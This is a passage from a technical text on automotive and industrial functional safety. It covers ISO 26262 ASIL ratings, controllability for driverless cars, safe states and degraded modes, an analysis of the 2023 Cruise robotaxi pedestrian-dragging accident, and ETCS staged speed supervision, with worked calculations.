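A different team might define the first situation as a pedestrian stepping out while the driver is looking away. This is rarer, so exposure falls to E2, but the driver cannot intervene, so controllability rises to C3 and the sum is still 8. Combining E2 for the rare lapse with C2 for the drivers who brake anyway would wrongly count the driver's attention twice and give only ASIL A. A third team might reach QM, since the standard permits C0 when the loss of a driver-assistance function leaves the car safe to drive.

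Sini and Violante analysed an automatic emergency brake by simulation. They switched the function off without warning and used a simulated driver who never brakes. They based severity on the impact speed, and controllability on the time left before the collision. They covered only failure to brake, not unintended braking, which has the higher ASIL in the illustrative ratings.

A simple calculation supports the C3 rating. Suppose the car and the lorry are travelling at 90 km/h, with the lorry 25 metres behind. A false alarm makes the car brake at 9 m/s², and the lorry driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The lorry hits the car about 2.5 seconds after the false alarm, while travelling nearly 60 km/h faster than the car.

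Designers could make the false alarm less dangerous by limiting how hard the system may brake. At 0.2 g, which Brewer and colleagues mention as a possible threshold for unintended deceleration, the lorry gains only about 3 metres on the car, so the event would probably drop to C1, and therefore to ASIL B. But a car at 50 km/h needs about 49 metres to stop at 0.2 g, compared with about 11 metres under full braking, so the limit would leave the pedestrian with very little protection. Applying the limit only at higher speeds would reduce the conflict between protecting people on the motorway and protecting the pedestrian, but the part that enforces it would then have to meet the stricter requirement.

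The two safety goals also conflict when a sensor breaks. Suppose the car brakes automatically only if its camera and radar agree that someone is there. This rule makes false braking much less likely, but if the radar fails, the car can no longer brake automatically for anyone. Switching the function off satisfies the ASIL D goal of preventing false braking but not the ASIL B goal of braking for people. If the car has a driver, that is usually acceptable, because the driver can still use the brake pedal and a warning light shows that automatic braking is off.

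Brewer and colleagues made no such allowance for the ordinary brakes. They assigned ASIL D to both unintended deceleration and loss of braking, because a driver whose brakes have failed has few other ways to stop the car.

### What an ASIL requires

The ASIL determines how good the hardware must be and how rigorous the software development must be. ISO 26262 sets three hardware targets, which are firm expectations for ASIL C and D and recommendations for ASIL B. They don't apply to ASIL A.

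| | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | none | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | none | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Random hardware failures that violate the goal, per hour | none | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁸ |

A single-point fault violates the safety goal on its own, with no safety mechanism to stop it. A residual fault is one that slips past a mechanism meant to catch it. If λ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, and λ_SPF and λ_RF are the rates of single-point and residual faults, then

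single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ_SPF + λ_RF) / λ.

A latent fault does no harm until a second fault joins it, and neither the diagnostics nor the driver notices it in the meantime. If λ_L is the rate of latent faults, then

latent fault metric = 1 − λ_L / (λ − λ_SPF − λ_RF).

Suppose the brake's electronics fail 500 times per billion hours. For ASIL D, at most 5 of those failures may be single-point or residual, and about 50 of the remaining 495 may be latent. The 5 failures also meet the hourly target of fewer than 10 per billion hours. A larger computer that fails 2,000 times per billion hours could reach 99% with 20 single-point or residual failures, but it would miss the hourly target, which limits the number of failures that get through, whereas the percentages measure the share of faults the design catches.

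A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, accumulate 300 million hours. At the ASIL D limit, about three of them a year would suffer a random hardware failure that violates the safety goal. At the ASIL B or C limit, about thirty would. Most of these failures might injure no one, since an injury also requires the car to be in the dangerous situation. ISO 26262 treats the hourly targets mainly as a way to compare a new design with established ones, not as predictions.

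The software requirements work much like IEC 61508's technique tables. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review of how developers verify machine learning, give code inspection and measures of how much code the tests run as examples of what the standard prescribes. The recommended methods change with the ASIL:

| Technique | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
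| Tests run every statement | highly recommended | highly recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Tests take every branch | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Tests show that each condition can change a decision | recommended | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |

The first row becomes weaker at C and D because tests that take every branch also run every statement.

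### Why an ASIL does not convert into a SIL

The requirements only partly support the common practice among engineers of treating ASIL D as the counterpart of SIL 3. ASIL D's 99% single-point metric is roughly comparable to the safe failure fraction that lets a complex single channel support SIL 3. But its hourly failure rate of below 10⁻⁸ lies in the SIL 4 band, and IEC 61508 highly recommends the strictest of the three testing techniques only at SIL 4. ASIL B is also hard to match to a single SIL, because its 90% metric suggests SIL 2 while the upper limit of its hourly failure rate matches SIL 3.

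No table can convert SILs to ASILs exactly, because the two scales measure different things. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the SIL as one-dimensional, since it involves only the probability of failure, and the ASIL as three-dimensional. A presentation by the US transport department's Volpe Center says that a strength of ISO 26262 is that it separates the risk of a hazard from the failure rate of components. The drawback is that an ASIL does not indicate how much risk reduction the function provides.

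The two scales also account for human recovery differently. In the pressure vessel analysis, the operator's response to the alarm was a separate factor that an analyst could remove. ISO 26262 always rates people's ability to avoid danger, while IEC 61508 includes such a rating in one optional method, the risk graph. Because the ASIL letter combines this rating with others, it doesn't show the driver's contribution separately.

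Two events with different ratings can both be ASIL B. In the first, rated S3, E4 and C1, the situation is common but at least 99% of drivers recover. In the second, rated S3, E2 and C3, the situation takes up less than 1% of driving time but recovery is unlikely. If each malfunction occurs 10⁻⁷ times an hour, each causes harm at most about 10⁻⁹ times an hour. Without a driver, the first could cause harm up to a hundred times as often, even though the components are just as reliable.

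Ward complains that people use the term "ASIL" too readily without its proper context. The label "ASIL B camera" has the same defect as "SIL 3 sensor", and the B may also depend on an attentive driver in the car it was derived for.

### Controllability without a driver

SAE, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over on request. At Level 4, nobody needs to take over while the car is within its operational design domain, the stated conditions it is meant to operate in. A Level 5 car has no such restriction.

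Brewer and colleagues assigned C3 to Levels 4 and 5 because some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals and no rule requires a backup system. They gave the same rating to Level 3, and to Level 2 if the driver has stopped paying attention, which they regarded as foreseeable misuse. For a lane-centring system that steers too little, the ASIL rose from B with an engaged driver to D without one. For a system that steers too much, the ASIL was D at every automation level, presumably because even an alert driver has little time to respond.

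*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that the higher ratings extend to existing brakes and steering, which inherit stricter ASILs than they were designed for, and that this raises costs. The rating for the pedestrian brake changes too. If a driverless taxi works in town all day, people step into its path on almost every trip, so the hazardous event becomes S3, E4 and C3, or ASIL D. Both of the brake's safety goals are then ASIL D, and there is no longer a human who can brake when the function is switched off.

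An empty driver's seat does not always mean a C3 rating, however, because the rating depends on whose reactions count towards controllability. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, quote a definition that covers only the driver. The wording that Brewer and colleagues reproduce covers all "persons involved", who may include passengers or people outside the vehicle.

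That wider definition affected the ratings of an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on German motorways. It moves along the hard shoulder at no more than 12 km/h. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) based its controllability on surrounding traffic. They rated its obstacle detection QM, because people can generally avoid something so slow. They first rated swerving into the traffic lane ASIL D, then limited the steering angle so that the vehicle would drift across the line slowly enough for other drivers to react. This lowered the rating for staying within the markings to ASIL B, but the steering limit became ASIL D. These ratings rested on expert judgement, and few road vehicles are as slow.

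A blanket C3 would hide such differences. It would also give the same rating to a car that pulls onto the shoulder after a fault and one that stops dead in the fast lane. Shinde and colleagues propose two measures to recover this information. Transferability, from T0 (best) to T3, is the car's ability to hand control to a fallback system and reach a minimal risk condition (a stable stopped state) before the fault can cause a hazardous event. Predictability, from P0 (best) to P3, is how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do. They combine the two as

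C_u = min(3, T + Δ_P),

where Δ_P is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. A predictable car that can usually reach the shoulder might be T1 and P1, so C_u is 1. If roadworks close the shoulder and the car can only stop in its lane, it becomes T2 and C_u rises to 2. The designers then have to qualify the original claim, collect more evidence or exclude such roads from the operational design domain.

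Using C_u to choose the controllability class could weaken the requirements on the fallback system that provides the control. If the car counts as C1 instead of C3, an ASIL D event falls to ASIL B. The fallback system might then need to meet only ASIL B, although it has taken over the driver's job. Crediting a human driver does not create this problem, because the driver is outside the system under analysis and the lower ASIL does not apply to them. To avoid it, Shinde and colleagues forbid counting the same fallback both as controllability and as a measure that satisfies the resulting ASIL, unless its availability is part of the system's definition and the engineers can justify it. They present C_u as supplementary evidence that does not relax the ASIL, but they also want it to inform the choice of controllability class. It is hard to see how it could do both, since the class helps determine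 the ASIL.

Demonstrating the 99% success rate behind C1 with 95% confidence would also take about 300 fallback tests without a failure. If the designers distinguish ten kinds of fault and twenty sets of road conditions, testing every combination would take about 60,000 tests. Shinde and colleagues have not calibrated their classes against accident data, and they describe the formula as an illustrative convention.

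C3 therefore seems the better default for faults that the car itself must handle, except where people outside it can demonstrably get out of the way. Designers can still count the fallback later, when they show that the whole architecture meets its ASIL, including any division of the requirement between independent channels. Even then, a C3 rating does not fully make up for losing the driver. In the earlier example, moving from ASIL B to D makes the hourly hardware target ten times stricter, but losing a driver who recovers 99 times in 100 can increase harm a hundredfold.

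In April 2025, ISO published ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. Ward, in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, calls it the first international engineering standard dedicated to the safety of automated driving systems. The vocabulary in a late draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), has no entry for controllability. Developers instead define risk acceptance criteria, which can be qualitative or numerical, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. The draft's worked examples include a quantitative risk balance and assumptions about injury risk that lie outside the automated system.

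A maximum number of incidents per hour resembles the tolerable frequency from which process engineers derive a SIL. With no driver to take over, the car has to meet this figure using whatever fallback it has. But the draft still uses human control as a standard of comparison. One example compares an unwanted steering intervention with a gust of wind, because drivers have proved able to cope with gusts. That comparison is of little use for a Level 4 car unless the car can correct for the disturbance as well as a driver can.

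ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), supplements ISO 26262 and leaves its ASIL table in place. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions expects the next edition of ISO 26262 to align with ISO/TS 5083 and to address systems that must keep working after a fault. ISO/TS 5083 was already marked for revision in December 2025, less than eight months after publication.

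## Safe states, degraded modes and systems with no safe off state

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both use the term safe state for the condition equipment should reach, and neither requires it to be a shutdown. When a fault disables a vessel's pressure trip, the plant can usually shut off the feed and stop, but a driverless taxi that stops in the fast lane of a motorway endangers the people behind it.

### What counts as a safe state

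IEC 61508's definition of a safe state requires only that the risk be acceptable, so a machine can be in a safe state while it runs. A note to the definition adds that equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one. Some safe states, such as level flight for an aircraft, last only while something keeps controlling the equipment, whether briefly or indefinitely.

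ISO 26262 defines a safe state more narrowly, as an operating mode of the item (the vehicle system under analysis) that carries no unreasonable risk after a failure. Normal driving does not count as a safe state, even if it is safe, because nothing has failed.

The definitions also differ in what has to be safe. In the versions Schneider Electric lists, IEC 61511 refers to the process, while IEC 61800-5-2, a standard for variable-speed motor drives, refers to the drive. On a hoist, removing the motor's torque puts the drive in its safe state but leaves the load free to fall. If the mechanical brake takes 0.1 seconds to grip, the load drops 5 cm and reaches a speed of 1 metre per second. Engineers therefore have to check a part's safe state against the hazards of the whole machine.

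Several related terms describe what equipment does after a fault.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The failure itself leads to a safe state | The vessel's feed valve closes when it loses its air supply |
| Fail-operational | The function continues despite the failure | A second flight computer takes over from a failed one |
| Degraded mode | The equipment runs with reduced function or performance | A machine runs at half speed after losing one of two safety channels |
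| Emergency operation | The system keeps risk acceptable after a fault until it reaches a safe state | Power steering works on half its motor until the car has parked |
| Minimal risk condition | An automated vehicle reaches a stable stop because it cannot or should not continue its trip | A robotaxi parks at the kerb with its hazard lights on |

These terms can overlap. A car with fail-operational steering may go through a period of emergency operation at reduced speed and then reach a minimal risk condition.

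Fail-safe designs often rely on the loss of energy. IEC's overview of techniques calls this "de-energised to trip", and the ILO Encyclopaedia gives the example of removing power from a machine's motor. But a design is fail-safe only for particular failures, which do not include a broken spring in the vessel's valve. The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 avoided the fail-safe concept because the concept suits fairly simple systems with well-defined failure modes, while the standard also covers complex ones. The 2010 edition does not explicitly use the concept either, but IEC lets designers apply it if they meet the standard's other requirements.

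A degraded mode needs protection that still works after the fault. Pilz, a German automation company, describes how two-channel machines can keep running when one channel has failed. It excludes single-channel systems because they have no protection left after a failure. The designers must also show that the residual risk stays below a limit they set in advance, at all times and in every operating state. This is stricter than limiting the yearly average, which could be low even if a few hours were very dangerous.

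### Stops and speed limits for machines

Machinery standards already define several states between normal operation and power off. IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. IEC 61800-5-2 defines corresponding stop functions for motor drives, as well as a safely limited speed function. The current industrial robot standard, ISO 10218:2025, covers speed and separation monitoring, which keeps a moving robot far enough from people to stop before it reaches them.

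| Function | What stays energised | What the safety system must monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop category 0, or safe torque off | Nothing that can drive the machine | Whether the circuit that removes the power works |
| Stop category 1, or safe stop 1 | The drive, until the machine has stopped | The deceleration or the time allowed for it, then the removal of power |
| Stop category 2, or safe stop 2 | The drive, during the stop and afterwards | The deceleration or the time allowed for it, then whether the machine stays still |
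| Safely limited speed | The drive, while the machine keeps working | The actual speed against the limit |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The robot, while it keeps working | The distance to people, and the robot's speed and ability to stop |

Using the motor as a brake sometimes makes a machine safe sooner than removing power immediately. A large saw blade may coast for a minute after a category 0 stop, which cuts power at once, but may stop in five seconds with a category 1 stop that brakes with the motor. The category 1 stop needs a working drive, so designers must provide for the drive failing partway through. IEC 60204-1 allows either category for an emergency stop, but not category 2, because the motor would still have power and could move the machine.

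A category 2 stop is useful when a worker needs to clear a jam and the machine has to hold its position. The motor still has power, so safety depends on detecting any movement and then removing the torque. Safely limited speed works similarly but allows the machine to move. If the machine exceeds the speed limit, the drive performs one of the stops.

For speed and separation monitoring, engineers calculate how close a person may come before the robot has to slow down or stop. A simplified form of the calculation is

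S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C,

where v_h is the person's walking speed and v_r the robot's speed towards them. The system takes t_r to react, and the robot then takes t_s to stop and travels a distance d_s while doing so. C allows for measurement error and for how far someone can reach before the sensors detect them.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot stops in another 0.3 seconds, and C is 0.3 metres. The required separation is about 1.2 metres. If the robot slows to 0.25 metres per second and brakes at the same rate, the separation falls to about 0.6 metres. The robot can therefore keep working in a degraded mode while someone stands a metre away, but it has to stop if the sensors fail to measure the distance correctly.

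### Graceful degradation in software

Part 3 of IEC 61508 applies a similar idea to software and calls it graceful degradation. Designers rank a system's functions by importance, so that when a fault leaves too few resources for all of them, the system drops the least important first. In the pressure vessel's computer, the program that records production figures might share a processor with the trip. If part of the memory fails, the computer stops recording and keeps checking the pressure.

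The 2010 edition recommends graceful degradation at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and SIL 4. The table's one alternative is to detect a fault and retry the operation, which is recommended at SIL 1 and SIL 2 but has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 3 and SIL 4. This seems reasonable, because retrying helps only if the fault was temporary, and a design for a serious hazard should not depend on that.

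Graceful degradation is compatible with the standard's advice against software that reconfigures itself, as long as the designers define the degraded modes in advance and the program only selects one of them. A program that generated a new configuration after each fault could reach a state nobody had tested.

The technique also depends on detecting the fault. If a pressure sensor were set to the wrong range, the computer would not detect a fault and so would not drop any function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reproduces a technical report by ISO and the IEC, extends graceful degradation to learned components, using low certainty in an output as the trigger.

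### When stopping is not safe

A saw can safely stop whenever a fault is suspected, because its danger comes from its own motion and nobody is hurt if it stays off. An aircraft in flight has no such off state. An airliner that loses all its engines at 11 kilometres can glide for perhaps 190 kilometres, but it still has to land, and its flight controls have to work until it does. Designers therefore provide degraded modes for the controls, such as one that removes some automatic protections and leaves the pilots to fly more directly. If a twin-engine aircraft loses one engine, it diverts to a suitable airport. Regulators limit how far the route may go from such an airport, so that one is always within reach.

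A patient who cannot breathe unaided will suffocate if a ventilator stops for long, and may suffer brain damage within minutes. But if the pressure in the patient's lungs is too high, the ventilator should stop pushing air in. A better response than shutting down is to vent the excess pressure, continue with a simple backup pattern of breaths and sound an alarm. If the backup also fails, a nurse can squeeze air in by hand, but this is a safe state only while the nurse keeps doing it.

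Whether a car in a tunnel should stop or continue after a fault depends on the fault. Suppose one of the car's sensors fails 600 metres from the exit, in a lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour at 80 km/h. If the car stops and recovery takes 20 minutes, about 400 vehicles would reach the obstruction unless someone closed the lane. If the car continues at 40 km/h, it leaves the tunnel in 54 seconds, and about nine vehicles catch up with it. Continuing looks much better, provided that the remaining sensors can keep the car in its lane and detect a queue ahead. If the car has lost its view of the road or its brakes are failing, an immediate stop may still be less dangerous.

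Stopping is a good default when nobody depends on the function and the place is suitable. A car may be in an unsuitable place when it has a fault or a minor collision, so its designers have a reason to let it move afterwards. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had built such a manoeuvre into its cars.

### The Cruise accident

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators after the accident, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the findings with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of the technical analysis redacted. The safety engineer Philip Koopman later merged the timelines and pointed out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) that recommendations on safety engineering were outside the scope of both investigations.

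At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi with nobody aboard and a Nissan in the lane to its left were waiting at a red light in San Francisco. The light turned green and both cars set off. A pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 35 km/h, throwing her into the taxi's path, and fled.

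The taxi's sensors first detected her 38 seconds before it hit her. While she was crossing its lane, the taxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. The software checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the taxi's path, but it did not consider whether the Nissan would hit her. She landed in front of the taxi 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Braking at that instant would just have avoided contact, but the taxi did not brake until 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 30 km/h.

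Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the collision either. Koopman contrasts this with the industry's usual claim that automated cars react faster than people. But only the second part of the accident is relevant to degraded modes.

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
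| 1.83 s | The taxi moves off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the taxi, which is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Cruise had designed the pull-over to move a car out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition. Depending on the type of collision, the car was supposed to either stay where it stopped or move to the edge of the road. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move. Its estimate of the pedestrian's position was also inaccurate, partly because the taxi's own body blocked its laser sensors from detecting her.

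The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even a correct pull-over would have required no movement. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the location as unsuitable. The taxi would probably have stayed still if either the type of collision or the lane edge had been identified correctly.

Exponent reported that no hardware or software had failed. The accident therefore falls largely under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. Exponent also accepted that an attentive driver would have known about the impact and investigated before driving on.

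The stop at the end came from a separate mechanism. Cruise ranked its degraded states by how well the car could still drive.

| State | Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Full, with a harmless fault | Finish the shift |
| DS2 | Able to drive within stricter limits | Complete the trip and return to the depot |
| DS3 | Reduced performance | Pull over to the side of the road |
| DS4 | Secondary driving system only | Slow gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
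| DS5 | Primary driving system lost completely | Stop quickly in the lane |

The taxi stopped because its software interpreted the wheel-speed mismatch as a fault in the vehicle. The software never classified or tracked the pedestrian after the impact, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. Without the mismatch, the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Exponent describes the final stop as immediate, but Koopman argues that the taxi was in a degraded state that calls for slowing gradually. The timing supports him. The taxi never exceeded 12.4 km/h during the pull-over and took three seconds to stop after entering that state, so its deceleration averaged at most 0.12 g, compared with 0.44 g in the first stop.

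Information about the dragging also spread slowly. Notes from Cruise's internal interviews suggest remote staff saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps within seconds. Yet shortly after midnight the press team, unaware of the pull-over, drafted a statement saying the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact. An engineer alerted colleagues to the dragging at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed regulators and city officials later that day.

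At those meetings, staff played or tried to play a full video and left the officials to notice the dragging. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead them. Smith (2024) cautions that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers none of General Motors' internal discussions.

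Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they respond after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### What a degraded mode needs

A car should sometimes move after a collision. There is good reason to move a car with a scraped door out of the lane, and San Francisco officials had complained about Cruise cars that blocked roads and obstructed emergency crews. The pull-over failed because its design allowed the car to begin it when moving was dangerous.

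A degraded mode therefore needs an entry condition that reflects how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until someone has checked the scene. Moving is then justified only if the chance that a person is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. An uncertain estimate of which side was hit cannot justify that much confidence, especially when the sensors have just lost track of a pedestrian. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving. They connected within five seconds, so the wait might have been short.

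The mode also needs its own hazard analysis, because it creates situations that rarely arise in normal operation. Across all driving, it is extremely rare for a person to be under the car, so the ISO 26262 exposure rating is at most E1. With severity S3 and controllability C3, the result is no higher than ASIL A. But the pull-over happens only after events such as collisions, when a person is much more likely to be under the car. If someone were there in one pull-over in fifty, and engineers rated exposure only over the occasions when the mode runs, the rating would be E3 and the result ASIL C. That result would overstate the risk per hour of driving, since the mode is rare, but it is a better guide to what the car should do once the mode begins.

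Switching between modes is a safety function and needs its own integrity level. Consider a robot that slows down when someone opens the gate to its enclosure. If the robot could kill someone at full speed, the switch to the slower mode needs the integrity level required for that hazard, because the person's safety depends on it. If people entered ten times a day and the switch failed once in a thousand demands, someone would be exposed to the robot at full speed about four times a year. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the latest consolidated edition of IEC 62061, sets requirements for machine control systems that perform such frequently used functions. In the taxi, the choice between staying and moving depended on a position estimate from the same perception system that had lost track of the pedestrian.

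The equipment must be able to reach the next state with whatever still works. A car that has lost its view of the road may be unable to reach the shoulder, so its fallback might be to stop in its lane, which requires little more than brakes. The equipment must also be able to detect when it has reached that state. Cruise's taxi was already at its destination when it set off, but a wrong label on a map prevented it from detecting this.

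A degraded mode needs a time limit because it usually has less protection in reserve. For a ventilator on battery power, the charge sets the limit. For a machine with one safety channel left, the limit depends on how likely that channel is to fail before the repair.

Finally, designers need a rule for returning to normal operation, or to any state with more movement or energy. Under the machinery standards, releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine, and someone has to give a separate start command. Cruise applied a similar principle to faults in the car. A degraded state meant that at least one failure was latched, so it stayed on record even if the symptom disappeared. Nothing comparable held the taxi in place after its first stop, which lasted a twentieth of a second. A car that has hit someone should need positive evidence that the person is clear before it moves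 again, and not just the absence of a pedestrian from its tracking data.

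## Staged responses: thresholds, time limits and the human operator

Cruise's taxi had five degraded states, but it still moved when it should have stayed still. Besides defining the stages, designers have to decide when each one starts, how long it may take, whether a person has to act, and what must be true before the equipment returns to normal. The whole response must finish before the fault can cause harm.

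### How much time a fault leaves

IEC 61508 defines the process safety time as the time between a failure in the equipment or its ordinary controls and the point by which protective action must be complete to prevent the hazardous event. For example, if the feed control on the pressure vessel sticks open, and the pressure rises from 8 bar at 3 bar a minute, it passes the trip point of 10.5 bar after 50 seconds and reaches the rated limit of 12 bar after 80 seconds. The sensor, computer and valve therefore have a total of 30 seconds to respond, including the time the valve takes to close.

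A slower cause leaves more time. If fouled cooling pipes make the pressure rise by only 0.05 bar a minute, the trip has 30 minutes to act. Designers therefore size the trip for the fastest credible cause.

ISO 26262 uses the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time from a fault to the possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. It starts with a fault in the vehicle's own electronics, whereas process safety time starts when the vessel or its ordinary controls fail. The response has to satisfy

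detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval.

Suppose a fault in a steering motor could push a car over the lane line in 500 milliseconds. A diagnostic check runs every 50 ms and needs three bad readings in a row, so detection takes up to 150 ms. Cutting the motor's power and ending its push on the wheels takes another 250 ms. The total is at most 400 ms, which leaves at least 100 ms to spare.

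The three readings guard against a single corrupted measurement, but each extra reading would add 50 ms. With five readings the response would take the full 500 ms, and with six it would come too late. A designer who wants fewer false alarms has to save time elsewhere, for example with a faster switch.

Some safe states take much longer to reach than the interval allows. If one half of a two-part steering motor fails, the safe state is a parked car, which may be minutes away. The system then has 500 ms to switch to the half that still works, which provides steering assistance in emergency operation until the car has parked. ISO 26262 requires a limit on this period too, because a second fault would leave no steering assistance. If the remaining half fails five times per million hours, the chance of losing it is about 1 in 1.2 million during ten minutes of driving, but about 1 in 8,000 if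 the driver carries on for a month and drives 25 hours.

### Four stages on a European train

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a complete example of a staged response. A computer on the train compares the measured speed with the permitted speed, warns the driver if the train is too fast, and eventually brakes. *A SysML Test Model and Test Suite* (Braunstein, Peleska et al., 2014) reproduces the speed margins for these steps from the system's specification, Subset-026. The margins are fixed for limits up to 110 km/h and grow with the limit above that.

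| Stage | Limit of 100 km/h: starts above | Limit of 200 km/h: starts above | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overspeed | 100 km/h | 200 km/h | The display shows the driver the speed at which the brakes will intervene |
| Warning | 104 km/h | 205 km/h | An audible warning sounds |
| Service brake | 105.5 km/h | 209.55 km/h | The computer applies the ordinary brake |
| Emergency brake | 107.5 km/h | 214.25 km/h | The computer applies the emergency brake |

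For example, the emergency margin for a limit V above 110 km/h is 0.075V − 0.75, up to 15 km/h. The European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024), which follows version 4.0.0 of the specification, includes the same kinds of limit.

The speed margins give the driver time to act. A train accelerating at 0.1 m/s² on a slight downhill takes about 11 seconds to go from 100 to 104 km/h. It reaches the service brake threshold 4 seconds later and the emergency threshold almost 6 seconds after that. A train that accelerates three times as fast gives the driver a third of the time.

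The computer can also skip stages. *Complete Model-Based Equivalence Class Testing for the ETCS Ceiling Speed Monitor* (Braunstein, Haxthausen and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a speed measurement that drops out and returns at a much higher value. If the new value is above the emergency threshold, the computer goes straight from normal running to the emergency brake. Requiring a warning first would delay braking when the train had the least time to spare.

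When the train approaches a stopping point, the computer works back from that point to calculate each threshold as a position on the track. A train travelling at 100 km/h, with an emergency brake guaranteed to slow it by 0.8 m/s², needs 482 metres to stop with the brake at full force (the figures are illustrative). The brake takes 4 seconds to build up to full force, during which the train covers another 111 metres, so the computer must command the emergency brake at least 593 metres before the stopping point. If the service brake takes 3 seconds to build up, its threshold is 83 metres earlier, at about 677 metres. Allowing the driver 4 seconds to brake first puts the end of the permitted range at about 788 metres. The real calculation also allows for errors in the measured speed and position, and for a train that is still accelerating when the computer intervenes.

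The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) calls the emergency brake stage the parachute. The indications and warnings are meant to help the driver avoid it. The service brake stage is optional and is meant to prevent frequent emergency braking, which can damage the train and track. If the train's computer has no connection to the service brake, it applies the emergency brake at the service brake threshold, so emergency braking starts earlier than it would with the service brake stage in place.

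The calculation depends on a reliable figure for the brakes, so railways reduce a train's nominal deceleration to one that the brakes will achieve with a stated confidence. The European Railway Agency's tool has a default of 99.9999999% on dry rails, meaning that no more than one emergency stop in a billion should fall short of that deceleration. A higher confidence means assuming weaker brakes, so the computer intervenes earlier and trains need more space between them. The agency also warns against confusing the reliability of the brakes with the target for the on-board equipment, which is allowed to fail to command the brakes when needed no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour.

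Some trains also have automatic driving, which controls traction and ordinary braking to keep to the timetable. It does not command the emergency brake, according to the European Railway Agency's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*. The protection therefore stays with a separate function that is not responsible for keeping to the timetable.

Cars that brake automatically have similar stages but much less time. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) describes a controller that issues a warning, then applies two levels of partial braking, then brakes fully. The thresholds often depend on the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) gives an example in which the car starts braking at 3 m/s² when 2.0 seconds remain, and increases to 6 m/s²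 at 1.6 seconds and 10 m/s² at 0.7 seconds.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car would reach the pedestrian in 1.1 seconds, so it skips the mildest stage and brakes at 6 m/s². That alone would not stop it in time, but after about 0.7 seconds it reaches the threshold for full braking, and it stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian. If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond to each command, it would stop less than 20 centimetres short.

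### Choosing the thresholds

A train computer can measure speed directly, but many systems have to act on a probability. Suppose an automated car detects something that could be a person lying in the road, and its software estimates the probability p that the hazard is real. The designers have assigned each of three actions a loss that includes both disruption and expected harm.

- Continuing costs nothing if the road is clear and 1,000 if the hazard is real, so its expected cost is 1000p.
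- Slowing always costs 2 in delay and leaves a fifth of the harm, so its expected cost is 2 + 200p.
- Stopping costs 20 in every case, for the delay and the risk to traffic behind.

| Probability p | Continue | Slow | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.2 | 20 | Continue |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 20 | Slow |
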